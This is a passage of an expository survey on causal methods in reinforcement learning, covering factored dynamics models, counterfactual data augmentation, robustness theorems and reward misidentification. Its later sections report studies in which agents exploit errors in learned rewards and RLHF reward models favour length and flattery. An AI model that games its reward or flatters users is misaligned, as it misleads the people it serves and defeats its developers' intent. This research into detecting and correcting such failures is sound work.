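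The pattern supports Ghosh and colleagues for games in which the agent has to work out an unfamiliar layout. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* also supports them, since agents that imitated exploring experts kept improving on unseen mazes. But exploration is safe in a maze and often isn't elsewhere. Zisselman and colleagues warn that one wrong exploratory action could be disastrous in some settings, and suggest adding estimates of each action's advantage so that the agent can avoid actions that look dangerous.

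## Do causal models of the environment make control more robust?

An agent can avoid some dangerous trial and error by learning a model of the environment's dynamics and testing actions in it first. This helps only if the model's predictions remain accurate in situations the agent hasn't met.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, give the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model predicts the next position of door A from everything: both doors, the clock and the robot's action. A factored model uses only what directly affects door A, which is its current position and the action. In general, a factored model has the form

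$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_j p\big(s'_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j\big),$$

where $s'_j$ is the next value of variable $j$, and $\mathrm{pa}_j$ is the short list of current variables (and perhaps the action) that directly affect it.

Both models can fit the training data equally well, but if the robot trained only in the morning, the data don't determine what the dense model will predict for door A in the evening. The factored model never receives the time, so its prediction for door A can't change. Keeping only the causal ancestors of reward would remove the clock. But if the task involved both doors, a dense model of the remaining variables could still use door B to predict door A.

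### Testing each dependency

Causal dynamics learning, the method of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, tests every possible dependency separately. For current variable $i$ and next variable $j$, it estimates

$$\mathrm{CMI}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s'_j \mid s, a)}{p(s'_j \mid s_{-i}, a)}\right],$$

where $s_{-i}$ is the current state without variable $i$. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much variable $i$ improves the prediction when the model already has everything else. Suppose the model gives a door's actual next position a probability of 0.8 when it knows the action and 0.2 when it doesn't. That transition contributes $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the average. Adding the clock leaves the probability unchanged, so the contribution is 0. The method keeps a dependency if the average exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.02.

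One test per pair is enough if the state includes everything relevant, each variable affects its own next value, variables affect each other only from one step to the next, and the next values are independent of each other given the current state and action. With 30 variables and one action, this takes 930 tests, whereas invariant causal prediction might have to search roughly one billion subsets for a single target. The method also doesn't require several labelled environments. However, if two variables always match in the data, it could discard both, because neither improves a prediction that already uses the other.

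The learned dependencies also show which variables the agent can leave out when planning:

- Controllable variables, such as the doors, are those the agent's actions can change, directly or indirectly.
- Action-relevant variables, such as an obstacle in front of a door, are beyond the agent's control but affect what it can control.
- All other variables, such as the clock, are action-irrelevant, and the method drops them.

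Because this division doesn't depend on a reward, the agent can reuse it for many tasks. But it fails on tasks like the traffic-light example, where the reward depends on something the agent can't control and that doesn't affect how the car moves. Wang, Xiao and colleagues accept this limitation and expect such tasks to be uncommon. The division can also keep variables that a task doesn't need. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many tasks involve only one or a few of the controllable variables, so its method also learns which variables the reward depends on and builds a smaller set for each task.

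### How much the causal model helped

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemistry task with ten coloured objects. Changing one object's colour could change the colours of others according to a hidden causal graph, while the objects' positions had no effect on colour. The method classified 99.1% to 100% of the possible dependencies correctly, depending on the graph.

At test time, the researchers moved the objects to positions far outside the training range and measured how well each model predicted colours. In one version of the task, causal dynamics learning was 97.3% accurate with both familiar and unfamiliar positions. The accuracy of Neural Production Systems, an earlier method that lets each variable depend on only one other at a time, fell from 88.0% to 35.7%. Across the experiments, all the main methods did about equally well on familiar states, but the accuracy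 of dense models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex settings.

These changes were extreme, with the standard deviation of positions rising from about 0.01 in training to 1,000 at test. A graph neural network, which assumes that every object can affect every other, still matched the causal model at a test standard deviation of 100 on the simplest graph and 10 on the two harder ones. The test also changed only variables that should not affect the predictions, which is when removing dependencies helps most.

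In a second task, a robot arm handled blocks on a table while irrelevant markers moved around. The method classified 90.2% of possible dependencies correctly, but most of these did not exist. It found only 61% of the real ones, mainly because the arm rarely touched some blocks, though 98% of the dependencies it reported were real. Even so, the method learned to lift and stack blocks from less data than the dense models, and it was the most robust to unfamiliar marker positions. In one of three runs, it wrongly relied on a marker, and its predictions became slightly worse when the markers moved.

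A causal model has no advantage when everything affects everything else. In a third task, objects on a small grid could push or block one another, so the correct causal model was dense.

### Recombining objects that don't interact

Many environments look dense only because objects interact occasionally. Any two billiard balls might collide during a game, but at most moments they move independently. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, use these moments to create new training data. Their method, CoDA, works as follows:

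1. Take two recorded transitions in which balls A and B don't affect each other.
2. Combine A's movement from the first with B's movement from the second.
3. Check that A and B wouldn't affect each other in the new arrangement either, and discard it if they would.

Each ball must also follow the same rules in both recordings, so a movement recorded on ice can't replace one recorded on a dry floor.

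With $n$ transitions and $m$ independent parts, there are up to $n^m$ combinations. For example, 100 transitions with two balls give up to 10,000 combinations, including the original 100. The new data still contain only 100 recorded movements of each ball, so the agent can learn about new arrangements but not about new ways for a single ball to move. Image augmentation is a special case in which the independent parts are the scene's appearance and its physics.

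The check in step 3 matters because the method copies recorded movements without simulating anything. Suppose A rolls from position 4 to position 6 in one recording, and B sits still at position 5 in another. If the check misses the collision, the new transition shows A passing straight through B, and an agent trained on it could learn to plan impossible shots. If the check instead reports an interaction where there is none, the only loss is a usable combination. The researchers therefore recommend a cautious check. For a robot that pushed and slid objects, they treated objects as independent only when they were more than 10 cm apart, and the robot learned about twice as fast.

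They didn't directly measure how much missed interactions harm an agent. In one experiment, they trained a prediction model on 2,000 transitions and recombined those transitions as if no interactions occurred. The model did slightly better than with no added data, perhaps because the errors discouraged memorization, but it still overfitted. Correctly checking for interactions when recombining prevented the overfitting.

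The next table compares ways of doubling a fixed dataset for an agent learning to play Pong. It shows the average success rate in percent.

| Recorded transitions | Recorded data only | Plus predictions from CoDA's network | Plus predictions from MBPO | Plus recombined data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 17.4 | 36.6 | 66.6 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 66.4 | 77.8 |
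| 250,000 | 78.2 | 44.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 |

MBPO was a leading non-causal method that makes predictions with seven neural networks. Recombining beat it at every dataset size, by the most when data was scarce. CoDA used a learned network to detect interactions. When the researchers used the same network to predict what would happen next, the agent did worse than with no added data. Detecting that a ball and a paddle are too far apart to interact is apparently much easier than predicting how they will move.

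### Generating the arrangements that a task needs

CoDA can't recombine objects that depend on something in common. If a robot moves two boxes with the same hook, each box's movement depends on the hook, so CoDA can't simply copy a box into another recording. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) handles this by learning a factored model. It generates new arrangements in which each small group of interacting variables resembles something in the data, uses the model to predict what happens next, and trains the agent on these predictions.

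The agent needs this extra training because a factored model doesn't automatically produce a policy that generalizes. Pool balls that are far apart now may collide later, so even when the next step depends on only some of the balls, the best shot can depend on all of them.

In a simple navigation task, the recorded data covered only an L-shaped part of a square. Within that area, a dense model had the lowest squared error, at 0.0014 compared with 0.0023 for the factored model. On new combinations outside it, the dense model's error rose to 0.0095, while the factored model's rose to 0.0033.

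A harder task required a robot to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table, but every recording showed it sweeping only one. The results table gives success rates in percent for two learning algorithms, BCQ and TD3-BC, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| New arrangements, dense model | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| New arrangements, factored model | 20.7 | 38.7 |
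| Arrangements chosen for the task, dense model | 15.3 | 26.0 |
| Arrangements chosen for the task, factored model | 64.7 | 84.0 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that causal structure helps control, because the last two rows differ only in the kind of model. However, the comparison favours the factored model because it was given the correct pattern of interactions, which a robot would usually have to learn from data. The best results also depended on knowing which arrangements the task would involve.

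### New variables and hidden causes

All these methods assume a fixed list of variables. CSR, a method from Yang and colleagues, can extend the list when the agent enters a new environment. It first adjusts a few numbers that describe how this environment differs from earlier ones, to fit the new observations. This step is enough for a new background colour in CoinRun. If the predictions are still poor, perhaps because the game now contains a new kind of enemy, CSR adds variables. It then ignores any variables that the current task doesn't need.

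CSR outperformed earlier methods on CartPole, CoinRun and Atari games after a few samples from each new environment, so these results show adaptation rather than zero-shot generalization. The theoretical guarantee that the agent can recover the numbers describing a change holds only when the state evolves linearly, although the method itself is not limited to that case.

A different difficulty arises when a hidden variable affects both the agent's data and the outcome. The example of doctors who treat severe cases aggressively shows how to correct for this. Suppose half of all patients have a severe condition. Doctors treat 90% of severe cases aggressively but only 10% of mild ones, with these recovery rates:

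| Condition | Aggressive treatment | Gentle treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% | 20% |
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| Average over recorded patients | 45% | 74% |
| Average if everyone received the treatment | 65% | 50% |

Aggressive treatment is better for both groups but looks much worse in the records, because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. The last row corrects for this by giving severe and mild cases their true shares of the population. This is called back-door adjustment:

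$$P(R \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_z P(R \mid s, a, z)\, P(z \mid s),$$

where $z$ is the condition and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone imposes action $a$ regardless of the condition.

The adjustment requires data on the condition or a stand-in for it. In tests by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, an algorithm that used stand-ins earned 65% more reward than standard methods when hidden causes distorted the data. DSAP, the method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, applies the same idea to agents that must reach many different goals, using a learned causal graph as the stand-in. If the graph misses an important influence, the adjustment will be incomplete.

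### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

The experiments so far show that building causal structure into an agent can help. Conversely, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its design.

"Robust agents learn causal world models" measures performance by regret, which is how much less an agent earns on average than the best possible policy. If regret is zero under every change the paper considers, one can work out from the agent's choices how all the causal ancestors of its reward affect one another. If regret is small, one can recover an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. The paper also proves the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient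 to find a low-regret policy.

The door game illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the agent can't see the doors but knows what the host will do. With probability $q$, the host puts the prize behind the right-hand door. Otherwise, the host paints the star on the left-hand door and places the prize as usual. Choosing left wins with probability $0.8(1-q)$, and choosing right wins with probability $0.2(1-q) + q$. These are equal when $q = 0.375$, so the best policy switches from left to right there. Someone who sees the agent switch at that value can calculate that the host normally puts the prize behind the starred door 80% of the time.

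If the host instead forces the lamp to hang over the left-hand door, the prize stays where it is. The best policy switches to the right-hand door as soon as $q$ is above 0. An agent that treated the lamp as a cause, and expected the prize to be under it 95% of the time, would not switch until $q$ reached about 0.47. The agent's choices therefore show whether it treats the lamp's position as an effect of the prize's location.

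Regret makes this estimate less precise. An agent that can lose up to 4 percentage points in the first version might switch anywhere between 0.35 and 0.40, so an observer could conclude only that the star's success rate is between 77% and 83%.

This kind of robustness is more demanding than the invariance in earlier sections. An agent that always follows the star wins 80% of the time in every environment. But following the lamp would win 95% of the time in environment 1, and choosing the door without the lamp would win 90% in environment 3. The star-follower's regret is therefore 15 points in environment 1 and 10 in environment 3. To have low regret everywhere, an agent must know how the lamp behaves in each environment and adjust its choice.

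The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent performs well under changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, and under random mixtures of these changes.
- The agent may know which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents that cope without being told.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward.

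The last assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such problems because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. No experiment has tested anything close to the first assumption, and an agent that copes only with new colours may have learned very little about causes.

A dense network could learn causal structure implicitly, so the theorem doesn't imply that engineers must build it into an agent. Richens and Everitt cite a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in training. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model, since the data may not contain enough information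 to determine one.

It also does not determine which goal an agent has. The proof assumes that the reward function is known and that the agent performs well under it. An agent that robustly pursued a proxy goal would also need a causal model of whatever affects the proxy.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the state. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and must succeed almost as often as the best possible agent. If it can do this for goals with up to $n$ steps, its choices determine the probability $P$ of each transition to within

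$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest shortfall in its success rate, as a fraction of the best possible rate. For a transition with probability 0.5 and a shortfall of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 steps and 0.075 for goals with 101. The method for recovering these probabilities gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and uses its choice to infer which is more achievable.

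The result requires long-term goals. An agent can act optimally for every goal that concerns only the next step without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

Pursuing many goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose two variables always change together within a single step. An agent can plan just as well without knowing which one causes the other, but if someone later takes control of one of them, the agent will need to know. The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state, so it doesn't cover robots with limited views.

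This theorem's assumptions also include the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a policy and a model to infer a goal. Their own method uses a policy and a goal to recover a model. An agent that responds to the instruction "reach the coin" by running to the right will fail whenever the coin is somewhere else, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

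## What happens when the reward is learned and depends on a spurious feature?

The methods so far assume that training supplies the right reward, but for many tasks nobody can write that reward down. A designer who wants a robot to feed a patient can recognize a good attempt but would struggle to define one with a formula. A common solution is to show people pairs of attempts, ask which is better, and train a network to score that one higher. The agent then learns from those scores. If the network relies on a spurious cue, it rewards the agent for producing that cue.

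### Learning a reward from comparisons

Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning the states and actions of one attempt, and let $r(\tau)$ be the sum of the network's rewards over its steps. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two totals into the probability that someone prefers trajectory $B$ to trajectory $A$:

$$P(\tau_B \succ \tau_A) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau_B))}{\exp(r(\tau_A)) + \exp(r(\tau_B))}.$$

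Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

An agent trained this way can fail through goal misgeneralization, where the reward is correct but the policy pursues something else, or through reward misidentification, where the learned reward is wrong. A misidentified reward predicts unseen comparisons well, but optimizing it produces behaviour that scores poorly on the true reward. A researcher can tell the two failures apart by using the learned reward to score both the failing policy and a good one. If the failing policy scores higher, the learned reward is wrong.

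### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran this check on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The trajectories came from an expert policy that took random actions to varying degrees. Pairing all 324 trajectories with one another gave 52,326 comparisons, which a program could label without error because each task has a known true reward. The researchers trained a reward network on these comparisons, then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The success rates are averages over three runs.

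| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the worse agent received the higher learned reward. In Reacher, the failing agent received a learned reward of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, while their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. More data raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but made little difference in Itch Scratching.

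The other kind of failure, in which the reinforcement learning is at fault, occurred in a simpler task where a two-legged figure runs forward. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward correctly scored the better policy higher, but the agent trained on it still did badly.

### The spoon behind the head

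In Feeding, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is never negative, but the network learned to reward the signed difference between their positions. Nearly every recorded trajectory approaches the mouth from the front. A simplified example shows why the comparisons didn't reveal the mistake.

| Spoon position | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
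| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | +10 |

The two scores agree everywhere in front of the face. Behind it, the learned score keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

The spoon's position affects the true reward, so a method that only discards irrelevant variables would keep it. The error lies in how the network uses the variable. Comparing environments would expose the error only if the spoon went behind the head in some of them.

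Reacher's failure did involve irrelevant inputs. The agent folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, high speeds went with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Even a small weight can add a lot to the learned reward if the agent can make the input very large. For example, with a weight of 0.01, a speed of 10 adds 0.1, but a speed of 1,000 adds 10. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically.

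In the Itch Scratching task, the robot flailed near the itch. Proper scratching requires the tool to touch the spot, move a minimum distance between contacts and press gently enough. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to learn this rule, but it didn't learn it. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

Missing information caused a different error. In a version of Feeding where the reward network received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time. An agent that also lacked this information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the failure came from the learned reward and not from the agent's own missing information.

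### How optimization leaves the data behind

Accuracy on unseen comparisons measures how good the learned reward is only on trajectories like the recorded ones. An agent searches for whatever scores highest, so if the reward network overrates some unfamiliar behaviour, the agent tends to find it. Tien and colleagues estimated how far the agent's states and actions had moved from the network's training data. In the Feeding task, the estimate was 4.7 when the network's input included the food and 45.7 when it didn't.

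Noisy labels made the problem worse. One simulated user chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Rewards learned from this user's choices were at least as accurate on unseen comparisons as those learned from a perfect user, but they produced far worse behaviour. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true one on the training data (a distance of 0.136, against 0.165 without noise) but further from it on the states the agents later visited (0.164 against 0.130).

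Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither produced good behaviour. The first penalized the agent for leaving the training data, using another network to estimate how unfamiliar each state and action was. Performance got even worse, apparently because the agent could now exploit errors in that network too. The second remedy was to collect new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the current agent, labelled them against each other and the old ones, and updated the reward. Test error stayed very low, but the agent still behaved poorly.

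The experiments use small networks and simulated users, so the success rates may not carry over to other systems. The gap between the learned reward's accuracy and the agent's behaviour is the more general result, because it requires only that the reward be wrong in some state the agent can reach.

### Length and flattery in language models

Developers of language models use the same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Length and flattery are the best-known cues that the reward model can learn to score in place of quality.

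Some of the reward's dependence on spurious features comes from the people making the comparisons. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. But reward models can also exaggerate such cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds problems with flattery and overconfidence in state-of-the-art reward models, along with sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models.

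*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization makes flattery more common when flattering responses are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring responses. Suppose 20% of the model's responses flatter the user, but 50% of the top-scoring tenth do. Training the model to write more like that top tenth would push the share of flattering responses from 20% towards 50%.

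The human contribution may be smaller than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at three collections of human comparisons and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Making the reward ignore a named feature

If a designer knows which feature to exclude, the reward model can learn to ignore it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance. Let $Z$ be the unwanted feature, such as length, and let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$. The reward is counterfactually invariant if

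$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Checking this directly would require a long and a short version of every response, identical in all other respects. Wang and colleagues instead use a consequence of it. Under their causal assumptions, a counterfactually invariant reward must be statistically independent of $Z$. They sort responses into bins by length and minimize

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m, m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

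where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on comparisons and $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are the same.

This penalty has a weakness similar to that of MISA's classifier. Suppose 60% of long responses and 30% of short ones are good, and a perfect reward gives 1 to good responses and 0 to bad ones. Padding a bad response wouldn't change its reward, so this reward is counterfactually invariant. But its average is 0.6 for long responses and 0.3 for short ones, so the penalty pushes it away from the correct values. The causal assumptions exclude this case by treating length as unrelated to the parts of the response that it doesn't affect.

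A second version of the method compares bins separately within the preferred and the rejected responses. If every preferred response in the example is good and every rejected one is bad, this conditional version does not penalise the perfect reward. Neither version guarantees counterfactual invariance, because independence is only a necessary condition. A reward that favours length on some prompts and brevity on others could satisfy it and still depend on length.

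In a test of flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained a language model on each reward and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward, all 50 responses to a prompt contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the first version of the penalty and 19.8% with the conditional version. The user's suggested answer was always correct in these prompts, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the method can remove a planted phrase, which is easier than teaching a model to disagree with a mistaken user.

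Another test used film, restaurant and shoe reviews, selected so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. For film reviews that mentioned music, it reduced bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on these film reviews to 88% but left bias at 9.5.

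The method also reduced an average measure of discrimination by age, race and gender from 0.121 to 0.084 in its conditional version and to 0.058 in the other version. Both versions had little effect on the general quality of responses.

### Separating causes without naming them

A designer may not know every cue in advance. CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to separate causes of preference from other features automatically. It works as follows:

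1. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$.
2. An encoder splits $h$ into a causal part $z^c$, with 128 numbers, and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$, with 512.
3. The reward uses only $z^c$.
4. An adversary learns to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
5. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from both parts together, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.

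The full loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}^c + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathrm{KL}^{nc} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The two KL terms limit how much information each part holds, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with a standard reward model; GoalRM, which learns features related to reaching a goal; and InfoRM, which limits information but doesn't split it. The first four columns of numbers show the percentage of comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly. The last column shows the percentage of new mathematics problems that a language model solved after training on that reward.

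| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar datasets | Mathematics, new datasets | Dialogue, familiar datasets | Dialogue, new datasets | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 89.6 |

The gains over the best baseline are consistent but small. InfoRM's score collapses in the last column largely because its language model often stopped before giving a final answer in the required form. For dialogue, another language model compared the responses. On new datasets, it rated CausalRM's responses better than GoalRM's in 31.6% of cases, worse in 17.8% and tied in the rest.

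A more direct test changed only the final answer of a mathematics solution. When the change made a correct answer wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. This is good evidence that CausalRM's reward depends more on correctness than the standard model's does.

The method may not separate causes from spurious cues in general. The adversary pushes anything that predicts people's choices out of the non-causal part, so if length predicts those choices, the reward can use it. The limit on the causal part may still remove length if it adds little to better cues. But the adversary and the limit both sort features by how well they predict people's choices, not by whether they cause them.

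Yang and colleagues prove that the causal features are identifiable, assuming that the data come from environments in which the spurious features vary and that the representation has the same distribution in all of them. But the training procedure pools all the comparisons and has no term that compares environments, so the theorem doesn't show that training will find the causal features.

### Named and unnamed cues

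Naming the unwanted feature makes the designer's intention explicit but leaves every other cue available. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization towards others. It cites earlier work in which training a language model to exploit length also increased flattery, and vice versa.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with two methods that were given the identity of the cue: Wang and colleagues' penalty, and ODIN, which separates the reward into a quality score and a length score. On mathematics, the standard deviation of the average reward across length groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the penalty and 0.12 for ODIN.

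They also added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected dialogue responses. When the phrase no longer indicated the better response, CausalRM was right on 70.6% of comparisons from familiar datasets, compared with 67.1% for the penalty and 66.7% for ODIN. CausalRM scored only 1.7 points lower than when trained on clean data, even though the phrase was a useful predictor in its training set. It isn't clear why. Removing both information limits cut its accuracy to 46.0%, but removing only the limit on the causal part lowered it by just half a point.

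### When annotators really do prefer the cue

The word "causal" is a problem for both approaches. If people choose a response because it flatters them, flattery is a cause of their choice, and a method that correctly identified the causes of preference would keep it. Excluding flattery requires judging that this influence on people's choices should not count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that "true" causality means what the user of the method believes to be true.

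How a feature should affect the reward can also depend on the prompt. Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, and a longer response may contain more useful information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, which matters more in a summary than in creative writing. A penalty that makes the reward ignore length for every prompt would remove this distinction.

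A separate difficulty arises when the cue usually accompanies quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that separating two features requires examples of every combination of them. They tested this with responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. The preferred response was the one with the higher value of

$$r = \tfrac14 \times \text{truthfulness} + \tfrac34 \times \text{instruction-following}.$$

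They varied the correlation between the two features in training, then tested the reward models on data where the correlation was negative.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy at a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The first column of accuracies hardly changes, so ordinary testing would miss most of the problem. Only pairs in which each response is better on one of the features show how much each feature matters. If the differences between responses are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is

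$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

which is 50% at a correlation of 0 and 14% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 there are none, and more data of the same kind can't help. In the full dataset the correlation was 0.63.

The people who make the comparisons can create similar gaps. In the dialogue data, those judging helpfulness mostly wrote ordinary requests, while those judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When prompt type and objective matched perfectly in training, all three reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried scored below 55% on mismatched cases. Mixing prompt types within each objective improved every model. Using an adversary to remove clues to the objective from the features helped further, but couldn't make up for missing combinations of prompt type and objective.

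### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore argue for collecting comparisons deliberately. A researcher could generate two responses that differ only in length and ask people to choose. If people choose the longer one, length is a real cause of their preference, and the designer has to decide whether it should count. Asking people for their reasons would also help, since a choice alone doesn't reveal which feature mattered. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies a related idea to training data. It adds artificial pairs that penalize the unwanted feature, which reduced the average miscalibration of reward models by 6.9%.

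*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies how to choose comparisons when the trajectories are already recorded. In three of its six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If every recorded agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success. A reward network may then reward the agent for stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal is usually in one place during training, or the key to fetch is usually yellow.

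The IMPEC method keeps the trajectories in a ranked list. It picks the trajectory whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward network, then collects comparisons until it finds the right position. If 15 trajectories are already ranked, for example, four comparisons are enough to place a new one, and its position implies the other 11.

The next table gives average returns over five runs, with standard deviations. The baseline is standard preference learning with the same number of comparisons.

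| Task | Baseline | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room, with water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava, with water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, usual goal position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door, usually at the top | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

IMPEC does better mainly because its reward network settles on the spurious goal in fewer runs. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and every method did badly on the door task. The labels also contained little noise, which matters because one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory relative to many others.

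Even well-chosen comparisons can only use trajectories that were recorded. In the water tasks, the data must include trajectories in which the agent stops somewhere other than the goal. Chen and colleagues included moving obstacles partly because an obstacle can block an agent in the wrong place and let the water settle there.

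## Why can invariance not separate an intended goal from a perfectly correlated cue?

Comparing environments, like comparing recorded trajectories, can rule out a cue only if the cue and the goal differ somewhere in the data. In the star-and-lamp game, the lamp failed the stability test because its success rate differed between the two training environments. Suppose the host now always hangs the lamp over the starred door. The prize is still behind that door 80% of the time, so following the star and following the lamp both succeed 80% of the time in every environment.

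The lamp still has no influence on where the prize goes. If the host later hangs it over the other door, following the star will still win 80% of the time, but following the lamp will win only 20%.

### Every test accepts both cues

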